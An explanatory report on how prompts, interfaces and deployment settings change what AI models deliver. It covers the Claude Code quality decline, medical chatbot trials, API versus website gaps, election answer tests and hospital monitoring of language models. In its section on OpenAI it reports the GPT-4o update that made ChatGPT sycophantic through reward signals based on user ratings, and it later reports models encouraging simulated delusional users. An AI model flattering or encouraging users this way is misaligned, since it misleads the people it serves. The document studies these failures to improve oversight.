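In 2026, many Anthropic employees were using a test version of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion fault harder to find. One affected how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to prevent the fault in most command-line sessions, even when employees tried the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When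 they later gave the code change and the related code to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, only Opus 4.7 found the error.

Outside benchmarks might not have detected the decline, because a benchmark that sends its questions directly to the API bypasses Claude Code's system prompt, default effort and handling of old sessions. It could have correctly shown that the model was as good as before while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

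### The independent audit of session logs

Users also collected their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit that Stella Laurenzo published on GitHub, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), gives the same totals and more detail. Claude wrote that text from one heavy user's logs of four software projects.

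| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic's incident report does not confirm any of these figures. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change in the report. By the end of March it had fallen further, to between 1.6 and 2.0. The three changes Anthropic identified as causes can therefore explain at most the smaller, later part of the decline, although InfoQ says the symptoms align closely with them.

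In replying to the audit, Cherny offered another explanation for the earlier part. On February 9, Claude Code introduced Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. Cherny also mentioned the medium default, but that came in March, too late to affect February. Because the new model and adaptive thinking arrived together, the effects of changing the version and changing the settings can't be separated in these logs. In a separate exchange, one user took Cherny to be acknowledging a fault that made adaptive thinking allocate too little reasoning, but no such fault appears in the April report.

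The audit attributes the decline to a different change, which hid Claude's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, and the audit's own estimates support him. The audit estimated the length of each block of reasoning from the length of a signature attached to it, since the two were closely correlated (0.971) when both were visible. By this measure, the median block had already shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. It was about 560 at the start of March and 600 after the reasoning was hidden. The estimates also show no further fall after Anthropic lowered the default effort, perhaps because this user had chosen a different setting.

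The user's work had changed as well. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, the user ran between five and more than ten at a time across ten projects. API requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because of this expansion and partly, according to the audit, because Claude wasted effort on failed attempts. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the last. Some of the new projects may have needed less reading per edit.

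One of the audit's most striking results is particularly weak. A program that searched for phrases such as "should I continue?" found 173 attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility after March 8 and none before. But the user had added each phrase after Claude had behaved that way, so the program was bound to find more cases in the period the phrases came from. The audit is good evidence that Claude Code worked differently for this user in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence of why.

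### Users' criticism and Anthropic's promises

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and others suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, but denied deliberately degrading its models.

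The evidence that Anthropic rationed Claude's reasoning by time of day is poor. In the log audit, Claude's estimated reasoning was about 10% longer outside working hours than during them before early March, and about 18% shorter afterwards. The audit nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was adjusting reasoning to server load. It cited large differences between individual hours, but the highest hourly figure came from only 13 blocks. Anthropic had not altered the model, but when it lowered Claude Code's default effort, it knowingly accepted slightly worse results in return for speed. Its denial leaves this out, although it mattered to users.

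Some of the outside measurements Nolan cites provide little evidence of whether Claude declined. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly equal, and they come from different models. Dave Kennedy of the security company TrustedSec reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, compared with the 3% Anthropic found on one evaluation. The two figures measure different things, since Kennedy's combines defects, security problems and task completion.

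Other critics wanted notice of changes. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, argued that a provider should disclose what changed, when, who was affected and how it will prevent a repeat. It judged that Anthropic's report met this standard, though the report came seven weeks after the first change.

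After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints. In a Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a user called data-ottawa asked why those checks had not caught the 2026 faults. This was probably because the 2025 promises mainly concerned the servers, while the 2026 faults were in Claude Code. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that its API and the system that runs the models were unaffected. This is consistent with better server checks, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made every change it promised.

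InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn's objection to the first set of promises. He noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, and complained that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations. His objection seems more justified after the second incident. Evaluations are noisy because they grade a model's answers, and some faults can be found without grading. Checking which blocks of reasoning Claude Code sent on the second and third turns after an idle hour could have revealed the deletion fault. The code did pass unit tests in 2026, so such tests are not enough unless they cover the right situation.

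Anthropic's promises from April 2026 are more specific. It said that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It would also measure the effect of individual lines in the prompt and restrict changes meant for one model to that model. It would test changes that might reduce intelligence for a trial period and release them gradually. Outsiders can see that Anthropic opened an account for announcements to developers, reset customers' usage limits, and warned developers about differences in default effort in the migration guide for Fable 5.2. But most of the promised testing would happen inside the company, so outsiders can't tell from these steps whether it takes place.

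According to InfoQ, one Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the length limits. The two accounts can both be true, because the user quoted general phrases such as "short and concise", while Anthropic had promised to remove a line with specific word limits. Other users complained that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which Anthropic's report does not address. If they are right, the different model would explain any worse results without a change in context.

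### Comparable incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known rollback had a different kind of cause, a change in training. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter users. OpenAI traced the problem to new reward signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The behavior therefore differed between versions of the model, and context played at most a small part. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

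OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update similarly failed to catch the problem. Its evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Users' complaints about Claude Code had been a better guide than the tests, but the trial users' approval of GPT-4o was misleading, because people may like an answer that agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts and give users more ways to test models before release. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

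Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, are closer to the Claude Code case. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the Codex team's investigation on October 31. The team attributed the complaints to several small faults, with no single large one, and to gradual changes in how people and the software behaved, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction.

That investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), by an outside developer, traced it to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started and had first reached users on October 1, 2025. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with measurements and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI fixed the fault the next day. It is unclear how many of the earlier complaints the fault explains.

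Vaughan (2026) reports that on July 13, 2026, OpenAI also lowered the limit on the context that Codex gives to GPT-5.6 Sol from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, of which Codex could use 95%. Release notes five days later described the lower figure as a correction. A session of 300,000 tokens would have fitted under the old limit but not the new one. The reduction may not have made answers much worse, since Belcak and colleagues found that this model lost little accuracy from compaction. But the model's advertised window was still 1.05 million tokens, so a programmer who knew only that figure would have had no reason to suspect that Codex was leaving anything out.

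## How people and interfaces change what a model delivers

A programmer who notices that Codex has dropped something from a session can type it in again, but someone asking about an illness often doesn't know which facts matter. A person using a hospital's website to ask about their father may never mention his recent surgery, and the model's advice then won't account for it. The person also has to read the reply, pick out the advice and follow it. A benchmark that gives a model a complete case and grades its answer skips all of these steps.

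### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested these steps with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They registered the study in advance and randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they would normally consult at home, such as a search engine.

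Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the study, including ones about gallstones and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what the patient should do from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had, compared with 47.0% in the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Since the models chose the wrong level of care almost half the time even with the full scenario, better conversations could have prevented only some of these errors.

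### Where the information was lost

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to users' difficulty in giving the model the necessary context. The transcripts support this, but they also show a loss of about the same size from participants leaving out relevant conditions that the model had named. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of the complete scenarios but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of participants gave a relevant condition as their answer, so in at least 31% of conversations the participant must have left out one that GPT-4o had named.

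Bean and colleagues closely read a sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. One participant with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but didn't say where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

The second loss came partly from the models. They suggested a little over two conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. Participants without medical training therefore had to choose from suggestions that were mostly wrong.

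In another case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other the correct advice to seek emergency care. The difference may have come from the small changes in wording, as in the experiments on tone, or from sampling variation. Each message received only one reply, so the transcripts can't show which.

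### Why simulated users did better

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The simulated results only weakly predicted how well people did.

A likely reason is that the simulation leaves out the steps where people lost information. A model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its context and can copy the symptoms into its first message. It also reads the entire reply, however long, and is good at recognising which of several suggestions fits the case.

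A researcher can instruct a simulated patient to be less forthcoming. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) limited the simulated patient to 80 tokens per reply and had it answer only what the model asked. But the researcher then decides how much the patient withholds, and only data from real patients can show whether that amount is realistic.

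The trial's participants were not ill, and real patients could do better or worse. A person with a real pain knows where it is and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or too tired to type much. The three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking for the missing facts, but it is less clear that it would stop people from overlooking a correct suggestion.

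### Models that ask before they advise

Models from 2026 don't reliably ask questions before giving advice. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested an OpenAI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four scripted conversations that opened with a vague message and revealed the danger later. One began "leg sore maybe pulled it". In later messages, the patient described swelling in one calf after a long journey, mentioned using hormonal contraception, and planned to massage the leg and go to work. All three models responded to the opening message with advice for a strained muscle before asking about the risk of a clot.

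The researchers then repeated the conversations with a system prompt that told the models to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a short summary for a clinician.

| Behaviour | No system prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
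| Corrected an unsafe plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation, but it didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. In one case, a vomiting patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The experiment was very small, with each model having each conversation once per condition, and the researchers wrote the patient's messages. It therefore can't show whether the instruction would have made patients safer.

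A question also doesn't help if the user doesn't notice it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, criticises replies that mix self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, and shows an example from ChatGPT-5.5. Sayres and colleagues studied how people react to such replies by watching them ask a chatbot about their own health. In the first study, nine of ten people answered at least one of the chatbot's questions when it also gave an immediate answer, and all ten did when it delayed its answer for several turns. In the second study, the replies were longer and the questions sometimes came in the middle, and only one of ten people answered any directly. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

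Length and position seem more likely causes than the immediate answer itself, since people in the first study received an immediate answer and still responded. However, the second study also included people who were not asking about symptoms and perhaps had less to explain.

Sayres and colleagues then placed the questions in the main column of the screen and the answer so far in a column beside it. They asked 130 people to try both this new version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The new version asked specific questions in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary one. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the new version and 3.29 with the ordinary one. People found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The layout and the model's behaviour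 changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also measured people's opinions of the advice rather than its accuracy.

### A randomised test of the system prompt

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on the effect of a single design choice. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Google offered users of its health app a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saw the same screen. Only the system prompt, which users couldn't see, differed.

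The control prompt instructed the model to answer health questions without diagnosing or recommending treatment. The other prompts listed steps in order: gather the relevant background, explain what is likely to happen at the appointment, answer general questions and suggest topics to raise with the doctor. Every version also kept a running summary, so the summary alone can't explain the differences in the table. The first two rows come from clinicians who didn't know how the study worked, and the others come from users' ratings.

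| Share of conversations with a positive rating | Minimal prompt | Structured prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive at every step | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Suited to the patient's health context | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| User felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| User felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| User was satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |

Clinicians rated safety about equally high for all versions. A structured prompt that asked for concise replies gave similar results to the standard one, so the sequence of steps seems to have mattered more than reply length.

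The size of the effect is uncertain, because only 79 survey responses came from the control group. A rough 95% range for the 16.8-point gain in feeling prepared runs from 5 to 29 points. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started a conversation, and the analysis covers 802. After excluding conversations that were empty, off topic or started in the wrong part of the app, they kept 46% of those with the structured prompts and 37% of those with the minimal one. If the structured prompts drew hesitant users into a health conversation, the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

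Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with users' ratings of the same conversations. A hospital that tested a new prompt only by asking visitors whether they liked the conversation could therefore miss a decline in the quality of the advice. The trial also doesn't show whether appointments went better. Tan and colleagues sent a follow-up survey two weeks later, but received responses for only 95 conversations, 22 of them from the control group.

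### Intake forms, memory and default modes

The evidence is weaker for other design choices, such as replacing a website's opening message with a form that asks every visitor about recent surgery. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares a structured questionnaire with a conversational version on the symptom-checking site Symptomate, using 116,890 completed sessions from 2025. Users chose which version to use, and people with different problems may have chosen differently, so even a large difference in the results wouldn't show that the form caused it.

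*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at hospital reception desks that assigned 2,164 outpatients either to nurses alone or to nurses working with a chatbot that used information about the particular hospital. The chatbot reduced repeated questions from 14.4% to 3.2%. It ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model, so fitting a system to its setting can evidently make up for many of a model's weaknesses. Because the trial tested the whole system at once, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the local information, the prompt or the nurses' supervision.

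Memory, which carries facts from earlier conversations into new ones, could solve the visitor's problem if the visitor had mentioned the father's surgery the week before. It could also bring in irrelevant text of the kind that changed answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which identical prompts drew different replies from real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than from a model with no history. This shows an effect on the text, but not whether the advice got better or worse.

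Defaults matter because most users keep them, as they did with reasoning effort in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues varied how much four models reasoned on two benchmarks. Of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, only GPT-5.4's score on a test of everyday reasoning changed detectably, by 2.2 percentage points. The benchmark questions are short and fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence for how reasoning effort affects long programming sessions or questions about complicated illnesses.

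### The same question through two interfaces

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests directly to a model. The public mostly uses websites and apps, which add their own system prompts, filters and tools. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions both ways to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. They sent each pair within seconds, in a fresh conversation with memory off, and repeated every question five times.

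All seven systems scored lower through the website than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points across nine benchmarks. Repeated answers agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the website. The gap in scores was much larger for some combinations of system and benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 19 points lower through the website on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The systems' rankings through the two interfaces had an average correlation of only 0.52.

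The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. Adding system prompts that people had published as the companies' own made the API's answers almost as inconsistent as the websites', but barely changed the average size of the accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than 3.4.) Changing the temperature had no detectable effect on accuracy. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies may also serve a different version of a model on their websites, in which case part of the gap would come from the model rather than the interface.

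Whether a model behaves worse through the API or the chat website depends on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in which a simulated user showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They tried each of 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT. GPT-4o encouraged the user nearly twice as strongly through the API as through ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way, with more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT. A tester therefore can't correct an API result by a fixed amount. When the researchers tested the same API model name again two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so a comparison between interfaces is only sound if both are tested at the same time.

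### The test of chatbots' voting answers

This problem became a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Faulty answers made up about 10% of ChatGPT's replies to these questions, 25% of Copilot's and 33% of Claude's.

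According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during a nonprofit's test because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, after Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers had judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate. Meta said the test had used a model meant for developers.

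Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Voters use the website, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Wang and colleagues' test results also suggest caution about ranking Claude against ChatGPT if the testers accessed them differently. But a 23-point gap between the two would be unusually large for an interface effect, and the website usually did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests.

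Web search is the most plausible reason for Claude's website to do better, because a model without it has no information about a recently changed deadline. Wang and colleagues turned search off wherever they could, so their results don't settle whether this explanation is right. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 test prompts about the midterms. If Claude searched equally often for the nonprofit's questions on the website, missing searches could account for errors in at most 8% of answers. An error rate of one in three on the website would then mean that Claude often searched and still gave a wrong or outdated answer.

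The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many answers the claim of "comparable" results is based on. With 100 answers from each interface, error rates of 33% and 25% would differ by little more than one standard error, so the comparison could easily miss a real improvement on the website. A convincing check would ask both interfaces the same questions several times on the same day and record whether the model had searched.

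The language of a question also affected whether it got an answer. When testers asked the same voting questions in both languages, 32% of the Spanish versions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones, even though the voting rules are the same in either language. A refusal may still do less harm than giving a voter the wrong deadline.

The API results are more relevant to the hospital because its assistant also reaches the model through an API. If a safeguard exists only on the provider's website, the hospital's visitors don't have it unless the hospital builds an equivalent. Good results from a consumer product such as ChatGPT Health don't show that the same company's model will do as well with the hospital's own prompt, search settings and interface.

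## A proposal for monitoring hospital models by capability

A hospital can test its assistant before launch with its own prompt, leaflets and interface, but any of these may change later. The same model may also summarise records in one department and translate instructions in another. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals monitor the abilities these tasks share rather than each task separately.

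### Why performance changes after launch

Hospitals usually monitor models in a way that suits older machine-learning models, which are trained for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on data from a particular group of patients. These models become less accurate as the hospital's patients become less like that group, so the hospital can expect a decline and watch for it.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals can't assume the same pattern in a general language model, because its developers didn't train it for any particular clinical task or group of patients. Most clinical work is probably unlike its training data from the start. The model's performance varies instead with the prompt, the deployment setting and changes in knowledge and culture. The Claude Code incident fits this description.

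Kellogg and colleagues call this "overfitting" to context. The term makes more sense when applied to the hospital's own choices than to the model, because it usually means that a model has learned its training data too closely, and a new prompt doesn't change what a model has learned. For instance, staff who refine a prompt on short records may end up with one that works badly on long records.

Changes in the patient population still matter. Kellogg and colleagues expect language models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. A model that summarises long records badly will perform worse on average if the hospital begins to treat more patients with long records, much as an older model would.

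### Capabilities and dimensions

In this proposal, a capability is a general function that many tasks use. The preliminary list has ten capabilities, five of which transform text: summarisation, information extraction, classification, simplification and translation. Two more, clinical reasoning and information retrieval, draw on medical knowledge. The other three are controls: checking facts and professional standards, refusing unsafe requests and filtering inappropriate language. A task can use several capabilities. To answer the question about the swollen calf, the hospital's assistant has to classify the question's urgency, reason about the cause and explain the advice in plain language.

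Kellogg and colleagues list nine dimensions on which to monitor these capabilities, including accuracy, tone and cost. Two of them, input robustness and equity, relate directly to contextual instability, and the proposal prioritizes both for every capability. Input robustness means stability when prompts or data quality change. Suggested measures include expert review, model judges and simple statistics such as the number of input tokens. Equity means performance across subgroups, which here include medical specialties as well as demographic groups. The hospital would measure it by splitting its other results by subgroup.

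Ordinary use provides little direct evidence of input robustness, because each patient's message reaches the model in only one wording. To find out whether another wording would have changed the answer, the hospital has to reword logged requests and rerun them. Token counts can show that inputs are getting longer, but they don't measure the quality of the answers.

### Automated screening and human review

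Staff can't check every output on every dimension, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend a two-tier system in which automated measures and model judges screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and people review the flagged cases.

To illustrate the workload with invented numbers, suppose a model writes 10,000 summaries a week and 2% of them omit something important. A judge that catches 80% of these omissions and wrongly flags 3% of the good summaries will send reviewers 454 cases a week. Of these, 160 contain a real omission, and another 40 faulty summaries go unflagged. At five minutes per case, the reviews take about 38 hours a week.

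Kellogg and colleagues therefore also want people to check the judge periodically, or "audit the auditor". Reviewers would have to read some of the summaries the judge passed, and in this example only about one in 240 of those is faulty. A judge may also have the same weakness it is supposed to detect. To notice that the summary of a long record omits an allergy, the judge has to find the allergy in the same long record.

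The proposal keeps individual monitoring for very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a clinician checking it. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations may need only core safety checks and staff review of a sample of summaries.

### A fault that three tasks share

To explain the benefit of pooling, Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model for three tasks: summarising hospital stays, drafting notes from recorded consultations and writing discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally flag missing information in each. The hospital discovers only by combining the flags that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length.

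The paper gives no numbers for this case, so the counts below are invented. The last column gives z, the difference between the two rates divided by its standard error. With n inputs of each length and an overall flag rate of p,

z = (rate for long inputs − rate for short inputs) / √(2p(1 − p) / n).

If length makes no difference, z falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time.

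| Task | Flags, long inputs | Flags, short inputs | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-stay summaries | 4 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 1.35 |
| Consultation notes | 5 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 1.65 |
| Discharge instructions | 5 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 1.65 |
| All three | 14 of 600 | 3 of 600 | 2.69 |

The combined figures give convincing evidence, though no single task does. Because z is only approximate with so few flags, a simpler check is useful. There are as many long inputs as short ones, so if length doesn't matter, each flag is equally likely to come from either group. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would then occur about 1.3% of the time, compared with 22% for a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1.

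The hypothetical hospital fixes the problem by shortening inputs before they reach the model. This fix would need its own test, because shortening a record can remove the same information that the summaries were already missing. Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping example inputs from every task, which staff could use to confirm that the tasks share a fault and that the fix works. They also warn that one fix may not work for every task.

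### When pooling misleads

Combined figures can hide a fault that affects only one task. Suppose only the discharge instructions fail on long inputs, with 8 flags for long inputs and 1 for short ones, while the other two tasks each have 3 flags at each length. The discharge instructions alone give a z of 2.4. The totals are 14 for long inputs, as before, and 7 for short ones, which give a z of only 1.5. A hospital that looked only at the totals would probably miss the fault. The exception for very high-risk uses might not cover discharge instructions, so the hospital should keep each task's counts alongside the total.

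Pooling tasks can also cause a false alarm if they differ in both input length and error rate. Suppose reviewers flag 4% of hospital-stay summaries and 1% of consultation notes, regardless of input length. If the hospital checks 500 long and 100 short inputs for the summaries, and 100 long and 500 short inputs for the notes, it will get 21 flags for long inputs and 9 for short ones. That difference gives a z of 2.2, although length has no effect in either task. The hospital can avoid this error by comparing long with short inputs within each task and then combining the differences.

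Monitoring by specialty makes the groups even smaller. If the 600 long inputs were split equally among ten specialties, each would have 60 inputs and an average of 1.4 flags. The hospital could have enough data to detect a fault in summarisation but too little to tell which specialties it affects.

A hospital that monitors many things will also get false alarms. Kellogg and colleagues mark 53 combinations of capability and dimension as priorities. If the hospital made one independent comparison for each and nothing was wrong, a z threshold of 2 would produce two or three false alarms per round on average. At least one comparison would reach a z of 2.7 in almost a third of rounds. After an alarm, the hospital should therefore repeat the comparison on fresh data, especially if staff chose the cut-off between "long" and "short" after looking at the flags. Kellogg and colleagues leave the thresholds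 and the frequency of checks for future work.

Some faults don't follow capabilities. An outdated leaflet can affect every task that retrieves it, whether the model is answering a question or simplifying instructions, without affecting other tasks that use the same capabilities. The deletion fault in Claude Code depended on how long the user had been away. A hospital would find such faults more easily by grouping its flags by search index, prompt version or software release. Kellogg and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, advising readers to check that a failure comes from the model and not the surrounding system, and acknowledging that retrieval and tools make the cause harder to find.

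The proposal's main assumption is that tasks which share a capability tend to fail together. Kellogg and colleagues report no data on this, and their examples are hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since different kinds of irrelevant text affected only partly overlapping sets of questions, even within a single model. Kellogg and colleagues also recommend that hospitals test related models when one model shows a weakness. This is sensible, but the tests would need a broad set of cases, since the affected questions can differ between models.

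### Recording each use of a model

Pooling requires comparable records from every task. Kellogg and colleagues recommend using MedLog and suggest adding a label for the capabilities each task uses. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedLog as a standard for logging medical AI.

MedLog creates a record each time software calls a model. For the question about the swollen calf, the nine fields could hold:

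- the time and an event number (header);
- the model and its version;
- the person or program that made the request (user);
- the patient concerned (target);
- the prompt and instructions (inputs);
- retrieved passages and intermediate reasoning (artifacts);
- the advice that the visitor saw (outputs);
- what happened to the father (outcomes);
- any rating or comment from the visitor (feedback).

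The software writes the opening fields before the model answers, so a failed request still leaves a record. It can add outcomes later, though the hospital may never learn whether an anonymous visitor's father had a blood clot. Event numbers can link calls that belong to one task. The artifacts field is optional, but a hospital needs it to trace retrieval faults.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. The largest trial, in New York, produced 2,914,264 records in 244 days, or about 12,000 a day. Three of the four trials monitored predictions about patients, such as whether they would attend an appointment, so they provide little evidence of how well MedLog works for a chatbot.

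Such records were nevertheless useful in the Bern trial of BEACON, a model that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The rate was similar for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending these early alarms to physicians.

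The log also showed a fault that staff couldn't see at the bedside. BEACON predicted lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Missing test results had evidently led it to underestimate those patients' risk.

Detailed logs contain sensitive information, and Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to involve patients, lawyers and security staff in deciding how to handle it. With MedLog, hospitals can keep full details for only a sample of requests, or collect more after a major update. Sampling reduces cost and privacy risk but makes rare faults harder to find.

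### Who acts on an alarm

Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance who will find the cause of a fault, who will repair it and whom to inform if a model goes offline. They favour a central team, because separate departments could each miss a fault common to all of them. However, a central team responds more slowly to a department's particular needs.

Someone also needs the power to stop the system. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes a talk in which Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who will have that power before they introduce a tool. The article separates three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging when it is safe to use again. Different people may make these decisions. For example, a nurse might override one piece of the assistant's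 advice, while only a manager could take the assistant off the website.

Taking a model offline is hard if staff depend on it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend backup plans for critical functions and regular practice without AI, so that clinicians keep their skills. They also note that staff can fix many faults without replacing the model, by changing the prompt, the document collection or the interface.

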